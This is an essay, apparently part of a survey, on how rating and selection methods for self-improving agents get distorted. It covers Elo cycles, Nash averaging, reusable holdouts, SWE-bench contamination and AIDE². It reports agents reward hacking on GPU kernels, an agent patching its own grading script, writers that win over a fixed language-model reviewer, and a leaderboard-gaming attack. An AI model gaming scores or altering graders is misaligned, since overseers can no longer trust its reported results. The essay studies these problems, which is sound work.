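*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) cites Goodhart's law as the reason to give up on formulas for how interesting a task is. People can recognise an interesting task, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or dull. OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of the tasks an agent already does well and asks which others would be interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the training weight of every task the model labels "boring" by 0.001, and weights the rest by learning progress.

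They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The task list contained 15 interesting tasks, 90 numerical repeats such as "collect 5 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time:

| Choice of training tasks | Interesting tasks, of 15 | Interesting and repeated tasks, of 105 |
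|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 |

The last column is the most persuasive because the agent also learned more of the repeats, though it hardly trained on them. The advantage therefore does not depend on accepting the researchers' view of what is interesting.

The language model also did nearly as well as an "oracle" that had been told which tasks were boring. This is weaker evidence of good judgement, because Zhang and colleagues defined the boring tasks as repeats. It shows that a language model can recognise repetition. Separate tests showed that this included compound tasks and synonyms such as "gather wood". Deciding which of two quite different skills is more worth learning is harder.

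OMNI therefore replaces a formula with a model's judgment as the proxy for interestingness. This is probably an improvement, since changing a number in a task no longer makes it count as interesting. But Crafter was an easy test of that judgment, because the model sorted a fixed list of tasks that nobody had optimised against it. Training a task generator to produce tasks the model judges interesting would favour tasks it overrates, much as best-of-n sampling favours answers that a reward model overrates.

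How soon that search would go wrong depends partly on why the judge agrees with people. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with those of crowdworkers with some college mathematics and of International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people, but they did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their ratings had little to do with the reasons people chose. A judge that agrees with people for the wrong reasons can rate ordinary problems well and still misjudge problems written to get high ratings from it.

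### Open-endedness as a target

The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues might seem to offer a better target, because it asks for novelty and learnability together. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after studying the outputs up to time t. Then a system is

- novel if, for every t and every T > t, some later output T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
- learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

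This excludes coin flips for the same reason it excludes television static. It also excludes a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels, because past channels do not help predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires a system's output to be novel and learnable, does not exclude useless novelty. A system could publish texts in an invented language and add new grammar rules every day. The texts would be novel because readers who stopped studying would find later ones harder and harder to predict, and learnable because readers who continued would predict them better. But the readers would learn only the system's own rules. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They write that steering such a system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness is an open problem.

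Their definition accounts for interest through the observer's choice of what to predict. They care most about human observers, but no person can assess every output of a large training run. They therefore suggest a "proxy observer" inside the system, and cite OMNI as early evidence that a language model can serve as one. Once training rewards outputs that are novel and learnable to the proxy observer, the system can exploit any difference between that observer and a person.

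An open-ended system can leave large gaps in competence even with a perfect observer. Go programs trained by self-play kept discovering strategies that surprised and taught expert players. Researchers later beat reimplementations of one such program using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

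## Scores that depend on the other agents in the population

Developers often measure game-playing agents, such as these Go programs, by their win rates against one another. A win rate is relative to the opponents, so it can rise or fall when the population changes, even if the agent stays the same. Many other measures are relative too, including XLand's normalised scores, which compare an agent with the best known mixture of agents.

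The game of rock, paper, scissors gives a simple example. Suppose that each agent always plays the same move, every agent meets every other agent, and a draw counts as half a win. The average scores depend on the mix:

| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three rocks, one paper, one scissors | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Paper scores 75% in the second population only because three of its four opponents play rock.

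Suppose developers now replace the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest after each round. Scissors disappears first, which leaves three rocks and two papers. Paper then scores 87.5%, and after three more rounds only paper is left. Its score is back at 50%, and the population no longer includes scissors, the one move that beats it.

### Cycles that look like progress

If a mutation brings scissors back, scissors will spread through the population of papers, and rock can later replace scissors in the same way. Each new champion beats the one before, so developers who compare only successive champions see what looks like steady improvement.

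Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, can turn such a cycle into a rising curve. They predict that player i beats player j with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. Suppose that each champion beats its predecessor 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 382 points. If developers add up these leads, the rating rises by about 1,145 points in three generations, even though the third new champion is identical to the original agent.

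A tournament among all three champions would reveal the cycle. Elo would give them the same rating, so it would wrongly predict an even match between every pair.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses a real cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version always beat Zen, an older program, but Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each player two extra numbers to represent cycles, predicted the right favourite in all three.

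Plain Elo is still used for selection. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes a system that evolves agents to turn questions into database queries and ranks them by Elo. The paper lists one advantage of Elo as that it "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics". Elo can average over such a cycle, but the average depends on how many agents of each kind are present.

### Copies of agents and copies of tasks

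Balduzzi and colleagues use three agents to show that an agent's Elo rating can depend on which other agents are in the population. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to +63. Elo then predicts that B will beat A in about two games out of three, although A still beats B 90% of the time.

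They warn that this can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training, which constantly creates copies. In their example, copying C raises B's rating. If the system then copies B, A's rating rises, and copying A raises C's. Selection can repeat this cycle indefinitely without producing a better agent.

Copies of an agent can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the population, the Elo ratings imply that A has only a 63% chance of beating C.

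Near-copies of tasks have a similar effect on average scores. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, task 3b is a minor variant of task 3a:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding the variant reverses the ranking. Someone who knows the tasks can remove the variant by hand, but this is impractical when a program generates thousands of tasks.

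### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that does not change when copies of an agent are added to the population. They convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero for an even match. They define a game in which two players each choose a mix of agents, and a player's payoff is the average log-odds of its mix against the other player's.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. In this game, it is a mix that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, the method takes the most evenly spread one. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its average log-odds against that mix:

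rating of agent i = Σ_j w_j A_ij

where w_j is the weight of agent j in the mix and A_ij is the log-odds that i beats j.

When the population has one each of A, B and C, every agent has a weight of one third and a rating of 0. If a second C joins, the two copies of C get one sixth each, and A and B keep one third each. Both copies have the same results against everyone, so splitting the weight between them leaves every rating at 0.

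The same idea works for the population with three rocks, using win rates instead of log-odds because the log-odds of a certain win are infinite. Each rock gets a weight of one ninth, and paper and scissors get one third each. Paper's average win rate against this mix is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 0, or 50%.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating depends only on its results against that agent. Adding weak agents to the population therefore can't inflate any agent's rating.

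A drawback is that small changes in the results can cause large jumps in the ratings. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents form a cycle, and a parameter gradually strengthens the first. All three are rated 0 just before the first agent starts to beat both of the others, and the second agent's rating then immediately drops to −1.5, equivalent to a win rate of about 18%. Near such a point, sampling noise could determine which agents a system copies.

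### Language models and cloned prompts

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rate language models by Elo. Users submit prompts and choose between two models' answers. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times, so the ratings partly reflect which prompts are popular.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers keep improving models on such a rating. Each model had a level for every skill, and each prompt weighted the skills. In every round, they added a new model that ranked first under the rating in use. If the average prompt puts 40% of its weight on coding and 10% on writing, an extra unit of coding skill raises the average score four times as much as an extra unit of writing skill.

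Over 32 trials, selection by Elo narrowed the models towards skills common in the initial prompts. The narrowing was stronger when the simulation also added prompts that separated the existing models well. Selection by an equilibrium rating kept the skills varied. The simulation is simple, but it shows that selection on a relative score can produce specialists when the goal is general competence.

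The equilibrium rating comes from a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. The more a judge prefers the king's model's answer, the higher the king's payoff and the lower the rebel's. The rebel gets the lowest payoff if it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player gets a higher payoff when the judge clearly prefers either answer, so it favours prompts that separate the models.

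They tested the rating on 500 real prompts and 17 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the judge, gave eight preference ratings for each pair of models on each prompt. They then added redundant copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly:

| Added prompts | Top model's rank by Elo | Top model's rank by equilibrium rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | First | First |
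| 250 exact copies | Far below first | First |
| 500 exact copies | Far below first | First |

The guarantee covers only exact copies. When slightly altered copies were added, the equilibrium rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 copies. The judge may have favoured its own answers, which makes the ranking of the models unreliable. This possible bias matters less for the robustness test, which compares each method's rankings before and after the copies are added.

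This experiment cloned prompts but not models. The evidence on cloned players' choices comes from theory and small games. When rock is duplicated in rock, paper, scissors, every move still has a rating of zero.

Keeping ratings unchanged when a choice is copied is harder in games that are not strictly competitive. Liu and colleagues show this with Chicken, where two drivers each swerve or go straight. Adding a copy of "straight" changes which equilibrium is most evenly spread, so the original method of Balduzzi and colleagues would change the ratings. Liu and colleagues therefore measure spread in a way that counts identical choices as one.

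### Ratings that depend on a few tasks

Nash averaging also works for agents and tasks, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Lanctot and colleagues object that this can discard most of the data. They applied it to eight agents and 54 Atari games, and four games received all the weight. They then added the scores of a human and an agent that acts at random:

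| Agents | Games that determine the ratings, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Original eight | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% |
| Ten, with the human and the random agent | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Only Breakout appears in both rows. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. But web shopping received 86.5% of the weight, so GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

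Suppose agent A scores 60% on 99 tasks and 50% on the hundredth, while agent B scores 50% on the 99 and 60% on the hundredth. Nash averaging gives half the weight to the hundredth task and rates both agents at 55%. The tie is reasonable if the 99 tasks are copies of one another, but not if they test 99 different skills. The scores are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the scores can tell the two cases apart. B would also tie with A if its lead on the hundredth task came from an exploit.

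Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, reply that the fault lies in setting agents against the hardest tasks. They compare models with each other on each task instead. If T(m, t) is the score of model m on task t, the payoffs are

- first model player: T(m₁, t) − T(m₂, t)
- second model player: T(m₂, t) − T(m₁, t)
- task player: |T(m₁, t) − T(m₂, t)|

A task that every model fails no longer gets weight, because it doesn't distinguish between them. Marris and colleagues then rate each model by how much a player would lose by switching to it from a stable arrangement of choices. They prove that adding clones doesn't change these ratings, however many players there are.

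On LiveBench, which has 18 tasks, four models tied for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They were strong on different tasks. Claude, for example, did well at generating code, and Gemini did well at summarising.

This answers only part of the objection. The method still emphasises the tasks that best separate the top models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small subset of prompts heavily influences their ratings too. Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some voting rules are unaffected by cloned agents, but extra copies of a task still count as extra votes. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because it lets evaluators decide how much each task matters, though evaluators must then find the redundant tasks themselves.

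Marris and colleagues also tested their deviation rating as a selection rule. They started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selecting by deviation rating brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game in both a strictly competitive game and a game with mixed interests. Selecting by average payoff did so only in the competitive game. Two small games are limited evidence, but they suggest that the choice of rating can affect what selection produces.

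### A yardstick that changes each generation

Clone-robust ratings still compare agents only with the others in the data. When every match has a winner and a loser, or a draw worth half a win, the average score in a population is always 50%, even if every agent improves or every agent gets worse. So if an agent from generation 3 and an agent from generation 30 each scored 60% in their own generation, those scores cannot show which agent is better.

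Developers still have good reason to use relative scores. *Escher-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which optimiser agents improve task-solving agents. As the solvers get better, later optimisers start with better solvers and would get higher absolute scores even if they were no more skilled. The system therefore compares optimisers on the same starting solvers and selects them by Elo rating.

Developers need a fixed reference point to measure progress across generations. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compares two ways of training an agent for a Chinese card game. Both agents improved against a frozen copy of their common parent, while the difference between them fluctuated around zero. Matches between the two agents could not have revealed their shared progress.

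A fixed opponent becomes less useful for measuring progress once every agent beats it. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), agents learn to move by playing tag, and the untrained agent has a fixed rating of 0. The learning agent's rating climbed to about 1,200 in roughly the first 5,000 iterations and then levelled off, although new strategies kept appearing. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to winning 999 games in 1,000, so more matches against the untrained agent would provide almost no information about further improvement.

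A wider set of shared opponents helps make scores comparable. *ShuttleArena* (2026) uses such a set to rate two branches of badminton-playing agents on a common scale. The ratings only summarise results and are never used as a reward. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that replaces its opponents with stronger ones in stages. The search ranks candidates only against others from the same stage, and adjusts their scores using a fixed reference program's results against the same opponents. A system that replaces its evaluator during the search needs a similar fixed reference.

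Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) combined a changing measure with a fixed check in *Digital Red Queen*. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, they selected a new program for its success against all earlier champions. Keeping the old champions as opponents makes cycles less likely, because a program that beats only the latest champion gains little.

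To check for progress, they tested the programs against human-written ones that had played no part in selection. After a single round, the evolved programs from many separate runs could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human programs, but a typical one defeated only about 28%. With more rounds, individual programs became more general. The success rate against past champions could not have shown this by itself, because the set of opponents changed every round.

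## Hidden tests and fresh tests

Most developers of self-improving agents check their results on data or tasks that were not used for selection, as Kumar and colleagues did with the human-written Core War programs. A careful design has three scores. The agent can see a public score and tries to raise it. A private grade, which the agent cannot see while it works, decides which agents survive. Developers judge the result with an outside test that affects neither the agent's work nor selection. They need all three because one agent can overfit the public score within a single task, and a population can overfit the private grade over many rounds.

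### AIDE²

The fullest example is AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, began with a simple research agent, a program that uses a language model to improve a piece of code by trial and error. One round goes like this:

1. A second agent, the rewriter, reads the earlier agents and their private grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
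2. The new agent works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the design of programs around language models. It sees a public score for each attempt and stops when it has spent a fixed sum of money.
3. The agent hands in one solution per task. The system scores these on held-out data and averages the results into the private grade.
4. The new agent becomes the best so far only if its grade is higher.

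The private grade affected selection. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score.

The main run took eight days and produced 99 rewrites of the first agent, some of them too buggy to grade. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that did the rewriting, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, got 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

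The comparison with the human-built agent is biased towards the evolved one, because the evolved agent's 0.778 is the highest of many noisy grades, while the human-built agent's 0.749 wasn't picked that way. The seven accepted rewrites raised the score by about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues regard shortfalls of 0.004 to 0.007 among the rejected rewrites as within the noise, so luck may well have decided some of the acceptances too.

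The outside tests are better evidence. Three of them involve the same kinds of work as the selection tasks but share no tasks with them: ALE-Bench (programming contests), MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) and FML-Bench (research code). The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, asks the agent to improve a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the selection set. The table gives averages with one standard error:

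| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the first on all four outside tests. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench, about one standard error on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task. After agent 47, AIDE² accepted two more rewrites and the private grade rose further, but ALE-Bench was the only outside test with a clear gain.

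Some of the changes are general enough to explain the transfer. For example, the first agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the summary made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

### Less reward hacking, and a repaired grader

Selecting agents by their grades could have favoured those that game their scores. To check, Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of SpecBench's GPU-kernel test, a kind of task that had not been used in selection. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it showed a speed-up of more than 2% in isolation but, when used to train a real model, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up.

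The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for agent 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. Out of 38 kernel-model pairs, these rates correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15. The fall of nine pairs is probably real, but the final agent leads the human-built one by only three. As in SpecBench, some of the failures may be honest mistakes, so part of the fall may reflect better engineering.

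Srikanth and colleagues could not establish which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another safeguard penalised suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed the outside benchmark runs, they found that the penalty had never changed which solution the agent picked.

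The final agent also repaired a faulty grader. The held-out scoring script for one task crashed on all test cases whenever one failed. The agent's code included a small patch that prevented this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that it fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. However, the patch means that code written during the search could affect how a private grade was produced, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers. Such a repair could also raise later grades even if the solutions did not improve.

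Noise limits the other conclusions. If a rewrite wins by luck, every later rewrite builds on it. The researchers also tested whether agent 47 was a better rewriter than the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades, 0.780 and 0.782, were too close to show which was better. The researchers considered a larger test too expensive.

### How a hidden grade wears out

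Selection can still fit agents to a hidden grade. Each time a system keeps one agent and drops another, the choice adds a little information about the hidden tasks to the population, including information about their accidental features. In AIDE², the rewriter also reads the grades of rejected agents.

The accidents are large on small tests. If an agent truly solves a share p of all such tasks, its score on n of them has a standard error of

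√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent's true success rate is 80% and it is scored on 60 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 5.2 percentage points. These numbers are realistic, since *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites several systems scored on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one of them at 78.3%. If 100 agents all have a true rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best score will average about 92%, an example of the winner's curse. Cutting the standard error to one point would take 1,600 tasks.

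Reusing a test repeatedly can produce larger errors than using it once to choose among many candidates. If developers fix k candidates before testing them on n tasks, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(ln k ÷ n). If they use earlier scores to design each new candidate, it can grow as √(k ÷ n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that a competitor can game a leaderboard using only the scores it reports. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. By a rough calculation, the combined answers score about 61% on this test and 50% on any other.

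An honest analyst can also overfit to hidden data by reusing it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels to be predicted. A simulated analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the hidden data, then combined 500 of them. The resulting program scored over 63% on the hidden data, although its true accuracy was 50%. A lineage of agents can inflate its score in much the same way if it collects many small edits that each seemed to help on the same hidden tasks.

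### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to make hidden data last longer. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the data:

1. It computes a candidate's average score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that this score was about right.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It adds noise to the threshold too.
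4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Candidates that do not overfit therefore reveal very little about the hidden data. With n hidden examples, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly n². To keep every answer within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, for m candidates and a budget of B, the number of examples must be of the order

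(ln(m/β) ÷ τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

For 100 candidates, an error of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the proof requires about 20,000 examples, before a constant factor that raises the number further. In the experiment, Thresholdout worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings than the proof requires. Few developers could run that many tasks when each one takes a coding agent a long time.

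### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. If a candidate beats the previous best score by a set margin, the Ladder announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of two points and a previous best of 70%, it announces 70% for a candidate that scores 71.5% and 74% for one that scores 74.3%. The announced score can rise at most 15 times before it reaches 100%, however many candidates the developers submit, so they can learn little about the hidden test from it.

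Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's announced best score is at most of the order (ln(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3) for k submissions. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k ÷ n). In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder barely changes a ranking that was already sound.

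Neither guarantee is useful with only 60 tasks. For 100 submissions, the Ladder's bound is about 50 percentage points, even ignoring its constant factor. The principle of revealing less still applies. AIDE² already accepts a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far, but it requires no margin and passes every grade to the rewriter. Adding a margin would make the final grade more trustworthy, but it might not produce a better agent, since Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting changes did no better over whole runs.

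A system that gave each of its lineages separate feedback from the same hidden tasks would need more of those tasks, much as a leaderboard needs more test examples when one competitor uses several accounts. *The Ladder* suggests running one copy of its method per team, which assumes that nobody enters under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competitor with M accounts raises the number of test examples needed for an error of ε to roughly M ÷ ε³, or 8,000 examples per account when ε is five percentage points.

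### Why similar agents do less damage

These bounds describe the worst case, and some popular benchmarks have stayed useful for far longer than the bounds imply. ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, had been reused for almost a decade when researchers built a new test set for it. Models generally scored lower on the new set, but those that had done better on the old one still did better.

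*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes. The paper compares 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. Agreement was also high among models from large automated searches on another image benchmark.

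Shared errors matter because selection can exploit only the differences between candidates. If a test happens to contain easy tasks, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. The table applies this to 100 agents with a true success rate of 80% on a test of 60 tasks:

| Share of tasks on which two agents get the same result | Standard error of the difference between them | Excess in the best of 100 scores |
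|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 7.3 points | about 12 points |
| 85% | 5.0 points | 8 to 9 points |
| 95% | 2.9 points | about 5 points |

Coding agents that descend from one program and use the same frozen language model probably pass and fail mostly the same tasks. If so, comparisons between them are more reliable than the standard error of a single score suggests. This benefit is smaller when the search keeps a more varied archive.

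Similarity between agents doesn't correct errors they all share. An easy set of tasks, or a shortcut that every agent has inherited, still makes the whole population look better than it is. Luck was also a much smaller problem from the start in the benchmarks Mania and colleagues studied, which had thousands of test images.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also become less useful over time without selection. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked repair tasks it had published in 2024, and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

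Tests can be faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

The second reason is that models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's release history that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

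The two faults make each other worse. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no one could solve these from the description alone, an agent could not honestly score above about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, selection on the benchmark would tend to favour agents that are good at getting the language model to recall old fixes.

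Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and much of the evidence on self-improving agents depends on it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, compares results from 27 methods, and 13 of those results come from SWE-bench Verified or part of it. The gains still have some value as evidence. If the language model stays frozen, the first and last agents in a run share the same training data, so contamination alone cannot explain a rise from 20% to 50%.

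### Fresh, rotated and private tasks

Some benchmarks keep adding fresh tasks. LiveCodeBench orders programming problems by date, and SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live collect recent problems from real repositories. A model cannot have trained on a task created after its training ended. Zhou and colleagues report SWE-rebench results suggesting that contamination had inflated some scores on SWE-bench Verified. But new tasks may be easier or harder than old ones, so developers have to run old and new agents on the same batch to compare them.

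Rotation means drawing a different sample of tasks from a large pool in each round. Suppose the best agent so far has a true success rate of 80% but was lucky and solved 55 of 60 tasks. If the system keeps that score, a challenger with a true rate of 85% has only about a 4% chance of beating it. If both agents take 60 new tasks, the challenger wins about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. The drawback is that the system must retest the best agent in every round.

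Developers can also keep tasks private. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, but also called for more privately written tests. One example it gives is GDPVal, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Such tests are expensive, and keeping them private protects only against training on the answers. A private test still becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between agents.

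### One set of tasks for each purpose

Zhou and colleagues observe that self-improving systems may use the same coding tasks to generate changes, choose which to keep and report the final result. They ask for a separate set of tasks for each purpose. A random split may not be enough, because tasks from one repository can share files, tests and typical solutions. Splitting by repository, date or type of bug gives a stricter test.

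Darzi and colleagues follow this plan in their study of coding agents that rewrite their own surrounding program. On Polyglot, they used 16 tasks to train a predictor of which edits would help, 64 to guide the search and the other 145 to report results. They also repeated each search twelve times, far more than is usual in reports of self-improving agents. The standard deviation of the final scores across runs was roughly two to five points. In one comparison, on a benchmark of short Python problems, their method averaged 87.0% and selection by clade averaged 85.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so even twelve runs were not enough to tell which method was better.

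A separate test set shows whether an agent improved, but not whether selection caused the improvement. To test that, Zhou and colleagues recommend a control agent that gets the same tools, budget and number of attempts but keeps none of the changes. They cite one study, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which evolved programs did not consistently beat a simple search that spent the same budget on the test tasks themselves. The evolved programs' gains also carried over only weakly to held-out tasks.

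## Alternatives to selection by one fixed score

Hidden and fresh tests show how far a score has drifted from competence, but developers still use that score to select agents. Other proposals change the selection method by replacing the evaluator during the search, choosing changes without using task scores, stopping optimisation early, or requiring agents to do well on several measures.

### Replacing the evaluator

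A population that faces the same evaluator in every round can adapt to the evaluator's weaknesses. In a control run by Iacob and colleagues, language-model agents wrote scientific papers for one unchanging reviewer, also a language-model agent. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, whereas human reviewers had accepted half of the human-written papers in the study's dataset.

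Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator improve too. Each member of its archive is a folder of code that holds the working agents, their evaluators and an agent that edits the folder. The search goes like this:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch. That evaluator grades every agent, so scores within the epoch are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers, which are new versions of the evaluator. The system scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with labels from people or software tests. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 human-written papers with the original accept-or-reject decisions.
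3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores from other sources, and re-scores an old agent only if the search returns to it.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values that the results make plausible. A challenger that judges 8 of 10 examples correctly gets about 0.53, and one that judges 40 of 50 correctly gets about 0.69. This makes it harder for a challenger to win on a few lucky results.

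A replacement can still be a mistake, but Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor and b the system's estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than η. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If estimates are within three points of the truth, replacing the evaluator can lower accuracy on the anchor by at most six points. The new evaluator may still be poor at judging work unlike the examples in the anchor.

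That limitation mattered for papers, because the anchor contained only human-written ones. A reviewer from the rival search, which kept its evaluator fixed, accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To counter this bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The reviewer selected under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers by the system's own writers. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the previous reviewer.

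The correction assumes that every paper in that collection deserved rejection, but no human reader checked this. Similar acceptance rates are a sign of fairness only if the two sets of papers are equally good.

### Did the changing evaluator help?

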